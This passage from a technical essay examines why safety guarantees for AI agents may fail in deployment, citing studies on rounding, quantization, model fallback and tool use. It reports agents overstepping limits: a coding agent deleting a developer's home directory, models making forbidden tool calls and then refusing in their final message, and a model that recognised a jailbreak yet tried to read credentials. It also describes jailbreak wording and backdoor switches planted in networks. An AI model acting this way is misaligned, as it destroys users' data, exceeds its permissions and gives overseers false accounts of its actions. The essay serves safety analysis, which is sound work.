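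The collision-avoidance proofs therefore did not fall short simply because they covered single outputs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from an invariant and a set of manoeuvres already proved to preserve it, then checks that a network chooses only from that set. The paper applies this method to networks that advise climbing or descending, with the intruder in level flight. The check succeeded for two of the eight possible previous advisories and failed for the other six. In one failure, the network orders a descent after an earlier advisory to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two successes don't make a whole encounter safe, because each new advisory becomes the previous one a second later and may be one of the six for which the check failed.

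If nobody can find an invariant, weaker results are possible. For each step, *Closing the Loop* (2026) calculates a set that contains every state the system could have reached, and checks that none of them is unsafe. This works for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 in one of its benchmarks. For systems with randomness, *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses a barrier certificate. This is a function that is never negative and does not increase on average from one step to the next. It is at most $\epsilon$ at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $\epsilon$, however long the system runs. This method would suit a model that samples its outputs at random, but finding such a function for the contents of Ana's disk seems much harder than finding one for two aircraft.

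For the stop signal, a good candidate for an invariant is "ending the harness ends everything the agent has started". This is true before the first tool call and must stay true after every later one. A command that leaves a script running in the background breaks it, even if the model asked first and Ana said yes. "The model asked before every action" is a weaker candidate because it can be true at every step without ensuring that anything will stop.

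## Whether the model that runs is the model that was analysed

The proofs about collision-avoidance networks treat each network as a formula over real numbers, but an aircraft would run a program that only approximates the formula. A company that serves a language model also decides how many bits to use for each number, how to group users' requests, how to pick a token from the probabilities and, in some cases, which model answers. Any of these decisions can make the identity premise false, and most can do so even when the weights are the same ones the researchers analysed.

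### Adding three numbers

Computers hold most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. Because of the rounding, the order of a sum can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and a model picks whichever of two actions scores higher. Deleting a file scores 2. Asking Ana first scores the sum of 1000, 4 and −1000, which the computer can add in two ways:

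$$(1000 - 1000) + 4 = 4, \qquad (1000 + 4) - 1000 = 1000 - 1000 = 0.$$

With the first order, the model outputs a question. With the second, 1004 rounds to 1000, which loses the 4, and the model deletes the file. Neither order is a bug, and software libraries generally use whichever is faster on the hardware.

The differences are usually much smaller than this, so they matter mostly when two options are nearly tied. If rounding moves each score by at most $\varepsilon$, an option that leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ wins whatever the order of operations. A proof that included such a margin would still hold despite the rounding.

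### Proofs about the formula and proofs about the program

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this can mean two things. Let $f(x)$ be the exact result of the formula, arranged so that a result of at least zero means the right answer. Let $r(x; \mathcal{E})$ be the set of results that the program can give in an environment $\mathcal{E}$, which covers the hardware, the number format and the order of operations. For every input $x$ in some region, the two claims are

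$$\text{theoretical: } f(x) \ge 0, \qquad \text{deployed: } z \ge 0 \text{ for every } z \in r(x; \mathcal{E}).$$

A verifier has theoretical soundness if its proofs hold for the formula, and deployed soundness (which the paper calls practical soundness) if they hold for everything the running program can output.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They planted a hidden switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version of the switch computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The network classified 98 per cent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.1 per cent at the other. None of the verifiers reliably detected this kind of switch.

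Other switches responded to the order of addition. With one of them, the same network on the same type of processor and software was right about 98 per cent of the time on batches of ten images, but almost always wrong on single images. All the verifiers detected this switch. They all missed a subtler one that only a few of the possible orders triggered, although none of the researchers' test environments triggered it.

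Because the researchers planted the switches, the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary network would fail like this. The failure matters most when whoever supplies the weights might be an attacker. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem. They expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations, which it would follow exactly, with the same precision and rounding.

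### Why the same prompt gives different replies

At a temperature of zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so a given prompt should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at that setting. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

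Ana's result can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic, unrelated to operating-system kernels) split long sums differently for different batch sizes. A common explanation for the variation is that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. This is mostly wrong, because the operations a language model uses to produce text give the same result every time if the whole batch is the same.

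Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar repeatability in another serving program.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared models' answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions to see whether batching affects safety. Automatic scoring suggested 63 changes of behaviour in the first study, but a human reader confirmed only 17, about 0.16 per cent of the full set. Across 15 models, the share of answers that flipped ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent, and more flipped towards refusing than towards complying. When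 Kadadekar reran 55 answers that had seemed to change, 22 changed again with standard kernels and none did with batch-invariant ones.

An effect of this size hardly matters for a measured refusal rate. It matters more for a claim that a model *never* does something, because a single flip would make that claim false.

### Fewer bits, fewer refusals

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, saves memory and often time. It can change behaviour far more than the order of addition does. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six small models. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard score for answer quality rose or stayed within two points. The worst case was a 4-bit version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and its quality score rose. According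 to the study's main judge, which was a language model, refusals changed by less than three points in versions with roughly five or more bits per weight.

Compression can also do damage when the weights are unchanged. While a model generates text, the server caches intermediate results (keys and values) for every earlier token, and this cache gets very large in long conversations. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed only the cache in eleven models and counted how many refusals turned into compliance.

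| Model | Cache precision | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 bits | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% |

Mistral's perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, got only 3 per cent worse at 4 bits, so an operator monitoring it would have noticed almost nothing. Most of these results come from simulated compression, but Qwen lost 30.3 per cent of its refusals with an 8-bit cache format available in vLLM, a real serving program. It lost 7.1 per cent with a more precise 8-bit format.

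Xu and colleagues trace the losses to compression using one scale for numbers of very different sizes. For example, if 15 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −100 to 100, neighbouring levels are about 14 apart and a value of 3 is rounded to 0. In some models the signals behind a refusal are small values like that, and giving each group of values its own scale restores most refusals. In other models it hardly helps. Kadadekar looked for internal signs of damage in the compressed weights and found none that reliably identified the dangerous versions. For now, testing the exact version that will run seems to be the safe course.

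Both studies tested openly available models, mostly with direct requests for harmful text. They don't show how compression changes an agent's tool calls, or whether any particular company compresses its models this heavily. Agents have unusually long histories, though, so a provider has more reason to compress their caches than the cache of a short chat.

### Faults between the network and the token

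Sampling settings can determine whether a model really never makes a forbidden call. In theory a language model gives every token some probability, so the sampler must discard unlikely tokens to rule the call out. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold. Suppose a model gives 99.5 per cent to the token that begins a question to Ana and 0.5 per cent to the token that begins a deletion. With a threshold of 0.99 the sampler keeps only the question, but with 0.999 it keeps both, and the model begins a deletion once in 200 times on average.

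The prompt template, which is the fixed text and markers that a server puts around each message, also matters. A different template is strictly a different input, so it threatens the coverage premise, but the cause is the same kind of setting on the same server.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a routing failure in a large commercial service. On 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too.

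On 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai words in them, and some code contained obvious errors.

The compiler fault was harder to find. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped on Google's TPU chips. The network computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed, so the highest-ranked token could differ between steps. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model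 configurations, and switching on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear.

With a fault like this, a network could give a refusal a probability of 99.9 per cent and the sampler could still choose something else. However, Anthropic reports worse answers rather than unsafe ones. Its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. This is less reassuring for an agent, which might delete something and may not be able to restore it. Anthropic said it had since developed more sensitive evaluations and would continuously run its regular quality evaluations on the systems its customers use.

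### When the harness changes the model

A provider can serve a network without error even though it isn't the network that was analysed. In August 2026, the developer Guillemot (2026) posted an account of losing his home directory, the folder that holds a user's files. He had asked Claude Fable to stop agents from filling his disk by giving each one a temporary part of the folder `/tmp`. When he said its script felt overcomplicated, Fable started an unprompted adversarial review of the design. The review set off a safety classifier twice, and the session moved to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

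Opus 4.8 noted that a link inside `/tmp` could make a deletion remove data elsewhere, which is the danger in Ana's scratch folder. It wrote a script that was supposed to delete only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete the home directory. Guillemot says the protection didn't work.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision". 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of that report, explains that the cleanup step after the test reused the variable that held the test's target, so it deleted the home directory, about 700 GB of data. Guillemot later recovered much of it. This is essentially one developer's account, and nobody seems to have examined the session independently.

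The coding error and the change of model are separate problems. The script would have deleted the files whichever model had written it, and testing it on a real home directory rather than a dummy folder was already risky. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch "may have contributed", and 24 Канал suggests that Fable might have caught the mistake. That is possible, but there is no evidence for it. Stronger or newer models make similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Opus 5 made one, and Willison (2026) quotes a description of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 doing the same.

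The switch made the identity premise false, even if it made no difference to the files. People can also easily lose track of which model acted. In his first post, Guillemot blamed Fable, and he attributed the script to Opus 4.8 only later in the thread.

Anthropic built the switch to keep its most capable models from helping with things like cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. So text Ana never typed could change which model is working on her computer. In Claude Code, switching is on by default. After a switch, a notice appears and the session stays on the Opus model unless the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your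 conversation with Opus 5* describes a further switch, from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, for flagged cybersecurity requests.

Developers who build their own harness have more control. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they have to opt in to fallback, each reply names the model that produced it, and they can list the substitutes they have tested. After a switch, however, later requests may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. The service also drops Fable 5.1's recorded reasoning at the handover because the substitute can't read it, so the substitute continues the job with less information than Fable 5.1 had. As a precaution, a harness could check the model name in every reply and block destructive tools when it isn't the expected one.

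Testers can run into the same problem. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has an optional setting that lets Opus 4.8 answer when Fable's classifier declines. A score from a test with that setting measures the two models together, so it would be misleading to read it as a score for Fable alone.

### Removing the serving software from the trusted base

The seL4 team removed the need to trust its compiler by checking the compiler's output against the C code. No close equivalent seems to exist yet for large language models, but several weaker measures would help.

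One option is a fixed build, in which the weights, number formats, kernels, compiler, sampler and prompt template form a single release. Any change makes a new release that needs its own evidence. This would be expensive for a company like Anthropic, which serves Claude on three kinds of hardware and would need evidence for each. It would also slow bug fixes, since each one would need new evidence.

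A customer would still have to know that the build is the one running. Attestation could help. The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, and the harness checks the signature before relying on the reply. If the signed statement covered the weights and settings, this check would expose a substituted model or a misconfigured server, but it would not show that the software is correct.

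Repeatable inference comes closer to what the seL4 team did, because it lets people check results. Someone with the same build can rerun a prompt with the same sampling choices and compare the replies token by token. At present a mismatch might come from a fault or just a busy server, but with batch-invariant kernels it would point to a fault or a different build. However, a rerun compares the program with itself, so it would miss a repeatable bug in token selection. The seL4 team compared the binary with a separate description of what it should do. For a language model, a slow and simple implementation could serve as that reference. The engineers investigating Anthropic's compiler bug had a small version of this, since their test code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The two implementations would round differently, so the comparison would have to allow small differences in the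 scores and treat near-ties with care.

How much of this someone needs depends on the kind of guarantee. Researchers who rely on tests can test the served build directly, rounding errors included, without using the ideal formula, while those who rely on a proof have to connect it to the arithmetic that actually runs. Most customers of a hosted model can do neither, because a reply may include the model's name but usually not the number format, kernels or compiler. They have to rely on what the provider tells them about those.

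## Whether a model keeps its behaviour when it is given tools

Even if Ana confirms that the server runs the exact model researchers analysed, and the harness works correctly, the coverage premise can still fail. Researchers often assess a model by sending it a short request and reading the reply. In Ana's agent, the prompts also contain tool definitions, and the model can answer with a tool call instead of a sentence.

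Let $h(p)$ be the probability that the model gives an unacceptable output to prompt $p$. If the test prompts follow a distribution $P$ and the agent's prompts follow $Q$, the two average failure rates satisfy

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{P}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[h]\bigr| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of prompts. If every agent prompt contains tool definitions and no test prompt does, this distance is 1. The bound then allows a model that never failed in chat to fail every time in the agent. So chat tests alone guarantee nothing about the agent, and only experiments can show how much the behaviour really changes.

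In an early experiment, GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of a set of harmful tasks in chat and 74 per cent when it controlled a web browser (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*). Results from 2026 studies range from almost no change to a model failing to refuse half of the requests it had refused in chat.

### Splitting a question among workers

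*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest study and reports the smallest average changes. It uses 60,112 scored answers from six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four benchmarks, which test whether a model relies on stereotypes, repeats common misconceptions, agrees with whatever the user believes, and refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

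Each model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second adds a critic, which is the same model told to look for faults in the draft answer. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model (a worker), and combines the answers in a final call.

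Models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time when asked directly, 75.1 per cent with ReAct and 75.0 per cent with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat results within two points of each other as equivalent, and both ReAct and the critic fell within that margin. Map-reduce scored 68.6 per cent, 7.3 points lower than asking directly.

Much of that drop seems to come from how map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions. Suppose a passage mentions an old and a young colleague, and the question asks which of them was forgetful. The options are the older one, the younger one and "not enough information", which is correct. A worker might receive only "Which colleague was forgetful?" Without the third option, its prompt gives no sign that the passage may not contain the answer, and the final call receives the worker's reply as a finding. Gringras logged the prompts in 150 map-reduce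 runs. Half of the original questions contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did.

Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 200 questions on five of the models. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers directly and 157 through map-reduce, and it now gave 186. GPT-5.2 recovered 40 per cent of what it had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options probably don't explain the whole drop, because in a separate experiment models did slightly better on the stereotype questions when they saw the full question without any options. Receiving only a fragment of the question may also reduce the number of safe answers.

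The average also hides large changes in individual models. On the questions about agreeing with the user, the average rate of resisting the user's view moved by 0.4 points across the five models with usable data. Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0 per cent when asked directly to 32.2 per cent through map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. One possible cause of Opus's fall is that some sub-questions repeated the user's politics or opinions. Opus resisted in 19 per cent of the cases where this happened and 46 per cent of the others, but Gringras looked for this pattern only afterwards, and the two groups contain different questions.

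A harness's instructions can also change a model's answers. Gringras ran four-call chains that differed only in wording. A neutral chain changed accuracy on the stereotype questions by less than four points in every model. When the instructions heavily emphasized looking for signs of bias, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Models more often answered that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did.

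Ana's agent could fail in the same way if it splits the job of tidying her computer among workers. The main prompt contains her rule about the scratch folder, but a worker might receive only "delete the old PDFs in the archive". The worker would run on the right model and the harness would work as its developers intended, but the guarantee would not apply to that prompt.

### A refusal that arrives after the call

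Unlike Gringras, who scored the models' answers, the other studies scored the actions that models attempted. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools from regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. The tools returned invented records to any caller. In each field, seven test requests asked for data the model should not fetch. Five used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training, and two were plain. The standing instructions also varied: they were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including some with legitimate requests for comparison.

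The researchers scored each model's tool calls and final message separately. They counted a gap whenever a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final message and revealed no personal data there. Under the safety instructions, this happened 219 times, in about 5 per cent of the runs with forbidden requests, and every model did it at least a few times.

Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that, because the calls come before the final message, some of these may be cases where the model fetched a record, recognised that it was private and then declined to share it. Such a refusal still keeps the data from the user, but a refusal after a delete call would come too late to save the file. Ana's agent could delete her tax return and then write that it cannot delete files outside the scratch folder.

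How often the models avoided forbidden calls varied widely with the model and the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 80 per cent of runs with neutral instructions and 95 per cent with safety instructions. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 31 per cent of runs with neutral instructions, 73 per cent with safety instructions, and only 16 per cent when the instructions encouraged tool use. With those tool-encouraging instructions, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

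Cartagena and Teixeira's conclusion that text safety does not transfer to tool calls seems too strong. A few sentences of safety instructions more than doubled the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call, and under the same instructions only 1 per cent of Claude's refusals included a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira also attribute most of Claude's lead to its avoidance of tools, since it made no calls in 74 per cent of the neutral runs. But these requests were for forbidden data, so making no call was usually right.

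In one of Claude's failures, a request told it to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. In its written reasoning, Claude identified this as a jailbreak and rejected the role, but then proposed to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It tried to read four production credentials. The harness in that run blocked the calls, but another version of the experiment had no such check. Nothing prevents the harm if the model relies on the harness to block such calls and the developer has left out the check because the model is supposed to refuse.

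Blocking forbidden tool calls did not detectably change how often models attempted them, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about ten percentage points. Blocking did reduce how often personal data reached the final answer, by 6 to 31 percentage points with neutral instructions.

### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira had no chat-only versions of their requests, so their study doesn't directly show what adding tools changes. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses matched sets of three requests. Each set has an ordinary chat request, a request for the same thing with tools available, and a version of the tool request with added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. The 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmful. The study uses twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call is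 unsafe, for example because it requests protected health data or leaves out a required approval.

The study tested five open models in a minimal harness with no memory or planning. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful requests in chat, and how many of those refused requests led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. The last column covers an attempt to fix the problem inside the network.

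| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe calls reversed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

How often a model refuses requests in chat is a poor guide to how often it makes unsafe tool calls. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls on more than twice as many of the requests it had refused. Command R called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, which makes it look the safest, but all of those calls were unsafe.

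To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues used earlier work on how networks represent refusal. As a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers recorded this point just before the model began its reply. They averaged it over harmful chat requests to get $\mu_{\text{harm}}$ and over benign ones to get $\mu_{\text{benign}}$. The refusal direction runs from the second average to the first, and a prompt's refusal activation $a$ is how far its own point $x$ lies along that direction:

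$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}, \qquad a = \hat r \cdot x.$$

In four of the five models, all except Llama, this activation was lower on average when the harmful request came with tools. In all five, a low activation also helped to predict an unsafe call. A randomly chosen run with an unsafe call had a lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one between 76 and 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

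If the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers therefore moved the point for each tool prompt along the refusal direction until its activation matched the chat version:

$$x' = x + (a_{\text{chat}} - a_{\text{tool}})\,\hat r.$$

For example, if the chat version scored 10 and the tool version scored 4, they added 6 units in that direction. This reversed only 13 to 34 per cent of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It reversed 90 per cent in Gemma, though Gemma had made few unsafe calls.

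Several things could explain why the repair worked only partly. It changes one number at one layer, while a network may represent refusal in several directions, layers or positions in the text. In Llama, tools had hardly lowered the average activation, so there was little to restore. The direction also may not control refusal in every model. After it was removed from Qwen and Gemma, both refused harmful chat requests *more* often.

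Most of the reversals happened because the model made no call, and between 80 and 96 per cent of the calls that remained were unsafe. Making no call is a good response to a harmful request, but in Mistral and Llama, a stronger push in the same direction that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten benign ones. A gentler push on Mistral reduced unsafe calls from 27 to 17 per cent of harmful requests without affecting benign tool use. The direction could therefore help someone monitor an agent, but it is far from a reliable way to control one.

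The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the chat requests never mention tools while the other versions name specific ones. Some of the unsafe calls may come from this difference in wording alone.

### Why the averages look so different

One study found an average change of 0.8 points and another found a failure rate of 52 per cent. Both can be correct because they measure different things. Gringras's ReAct harness offered a calculator, a search of the question's text and a scratchpad. None of these tools can do harm, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used one. Gringras's study therefore shows that extra reasoning steps need not change a model's answers much on average. It doesn't test whether a model that answers well will also act well when it can read someone's medical records.

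The calculations differ too. Gringras reports a net change, in which gains and losses cancel out, while Gupta and colleagues start with the requests that the model refused in chat and count how many it acts on when given tools. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it acts on 14 of those 70 but refuses 14 of the other 30. Its overall refusal rate is still 70 per cent, so the net change is zero, but Gupta and colleagues' method gives a failure rate of 20 per cent.

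Some changes cancelled out in this way in Gringras's data. When the same model answered the same question directly and through a harness, 14.8 per cent of the pairs received different safety scores. A developer who needs a refusal rate could accept changes that cancel out, but someone relying on a claim about each prompt could not.

The figures from Gupta and colleagues also show how much information a chat refusal carries. Let $R$ mean that the model refused in chat and $U$ that it made an unsafe call with tools. The rate of unsafe calls among requests that it did *not* refuse is

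$$\Pr(U \mid \text{not } R) = \frac{\Pr(U) - \Pr(R)\,\Pr(U \mid R)}{1 - \Pr(R)}.$$

Qwen made unsafe calls on 54.4 per cent of all harmful requests and on 52 per cent of those it had refused in chat, which implies a rate of about 62 per cent for those it had not refused. Llama made unsafe calls on about 23 per cent of the requests it had refused and about 48 per cent of those it had not. A refusal in chat therefore makes an unsafe call less likely, by about half in Llama but only slightly in Qwen. This is some transfer from text to action, but much less than a guarantee would need.

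### Ordinary requests, mock tools and older models

Jailbreaks account for some of these failures, but models also fail on ordinary requests. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. In one example, the user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and called it an internal correction. The model refused because of the limit when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had them.

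With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules or tried to in 63 per cent of the simplest cases and 85 per cent of those with ambiguous wording. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 0 and 76 per cent. These rates can't show whether tools changed the models' behaviour, because a model without tools could not make a forbidden transfer. They do show that both models could break a clear rule without anyone trying to trick them.

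In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models, with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks. Each request included the address of a relevant web page, and the models had a tool for fetching it. The models fetched the page for between 8 and 90 per cent of the requests. In 33.6 per cent of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn as the tool call. The model had not yet seen the page, so the page's contents cannot have prompted the refusal. This is stronger evidence of a mismatch between words and actions than the 219 cases in Cartagena and Teixeira's study.

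However, fetching a page does little harm in itself, and a model can give a harmful answer without using the tool. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8 per cent of the harmful requests, but it answered many of the others from memory, and 67 per cent of its responses were harmful overall. It would have seemed the safest of the seven models if the test had counted only tool calls.

All the tools in these studies were simulated or returned stored pages. Real services require passwords and check permissions, which would stop some of the calls. A model might also behave differently if it recognised a test. The tests also wouldn't detect a call that looks safe but does harm when it runs, because they mostly score the call or the final answer.

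The studies are also limited by the models they tested. Gupta and colleagues tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters, some of them years old, and the commercial models in the other studies have newer versions. Nawal and colleagues also tested three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which fetched pages for between 21 and 44 per cent of harmful requests and nearly all benign ones, so the models did distinguish between the two. Because the models tested are not the newest, the exact percentages may be a poor guide to an agent that Ana installs today, though the destructive actions that Anthropic reported in Mythos 5 suggest that newer models can act unsafely too.

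### Does training on tool use close the gap?

Developers can reply that all this reflects an outdated way of training. If safety training consists mainly of written refusals, a model may learn to write refusals without learning to withhold tool calls. They can argue that training the model on tool use should fix the problem, and developers already train models with particular tools and harnesses.

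In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training scores its work. Reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow fault produces much broader misbehaviour. According to Gringras, MacDiarmid's team showed that safety training with human feedback did not prevent this misbehaviour when the model moved from chat to agentic tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, outside tool use, common remedies can hide such misbehaviour until something in the prompt triggers it. A model could then pass its chat tests because they do not contain the trigger.

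Training can also carry over to tool use better than this suggests. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. The rate of harmful page fetches still fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and all three models still fetched pages for at least 94.9 per cent of benign requests.

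The other four models did less well. Two stopped calling the tool for benign requests, one kept repeating the same tool-call text, and the smallest Llama made about a fifth fewer benign calls. Nawal and colleagues ran this training only once per model, so the differences could partly be chance. Even the three successful models made some harmful calls.

Researchers have begun to train models directly on actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several methods. One combines refusals of harmful tasks with complete examples of benign tool use. Another trains an agent in a sandbox to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports signs that developers' own safety training may not carry over to complex agentic tasks. The researchers then added their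 own safety training, and its benefits survived later training for helpfulness, whereas earlier work had often found that further training wears safety away.

So training on tool use probably narrows the gap, and testing with tools can extend the evidence to more of an agent's prompts. But Nawal and colleagues' successful fine-tuning involved one tool that only reads web pages, and they leave open whether the improvement would extend to tools that change things. If Ana's delete tool is unlike the tools used in a model's training and tests, someone still has to check whether the model behaves as well with it as with those tools.

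## How an output becomes an action

Suppose the model in Ana's agent handles its delete tool as well as it did in tests, and every call it emits names a path inside the scratch folder. Her other files are safe only if the translation premise also holds, meaning that an acceptable output leads only to effects she permits. Several programs, written by different people, stand between the output and the disk, and each has its own rules for interpreting text.

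### One deletion, stage by stage

Suppose the model writes a call to delete `/home/ana/scratch/old photos`. The server joins the model's tokens into text in a format such as JSON, which uses quotation marks and brackets to show where each argument begins and ends. If the reply hits its length limit partway through, the path may stop at `/home/ana`. A strict parser rejects the unfinished call. A lenient one may add the missing quotation mark and bracket, turning the call into a valid request to delete Ana's home directory. Anyone who relies on a guarantee about complete outputs assumes that the harness never runs an incomplete one.

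*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists half-written calls as a known hazard and recommends repairing a malformed call only if it has exactly one possible meaning. The paper catalogues 30 decisions that harness developers face, based on building a desktop harness called Crewroom and testing ten others by hand.

The harness then checks the arguments. It might test whether the path begins with `/home/ana/scratch`, but `/home/ana/scratch-backup` also passes because the test compares characters, not folders. A check may also cover only arguments called "path" and miss a new tool whose argument has another name. The developer who wrote the check assumes that any text it accepts leads to a permitted file.

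Next, the tool wrapper prepares the deletion. If the path is relative, such as `old photos`, its location depends on the folder the process is working in, and an earlier command may have changed which folder that is. The wrapper's developer assumes the model's output was based on the same folder.

Many wrappers pass a line of text to a command shell. The shell splits the line at spaces, replaces `~` with the home directory, fills in variables such as `$HOME`, and expands `*` into a list of files. Whoever built the line assumes the shell will split it as intended.

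The operating system then checks whether Ana's account has permission to delete the file. The agent usually runs under her account, so it can delete nearly all her files. The system's designers assumed that a program running as Ana has her authority, and they made no provision for a rule about one folder that she typed into a chat.

The file system finds the file by following the path one folder at a time, including any links. On most Macs and Windows computers, it also treats `Photos` and `photos` as the same name. A developer who checks only the text of the path assumes that neither links nor capitalization affects which file the system finds.

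Finally, a report goes back to the model. The delete program returns zero for success, but the common command `rm -f` also returns zero if the file never existed. The wrapper turns this number into a sentence, the harness may shorten it, and the model's next output depends on the result being true.

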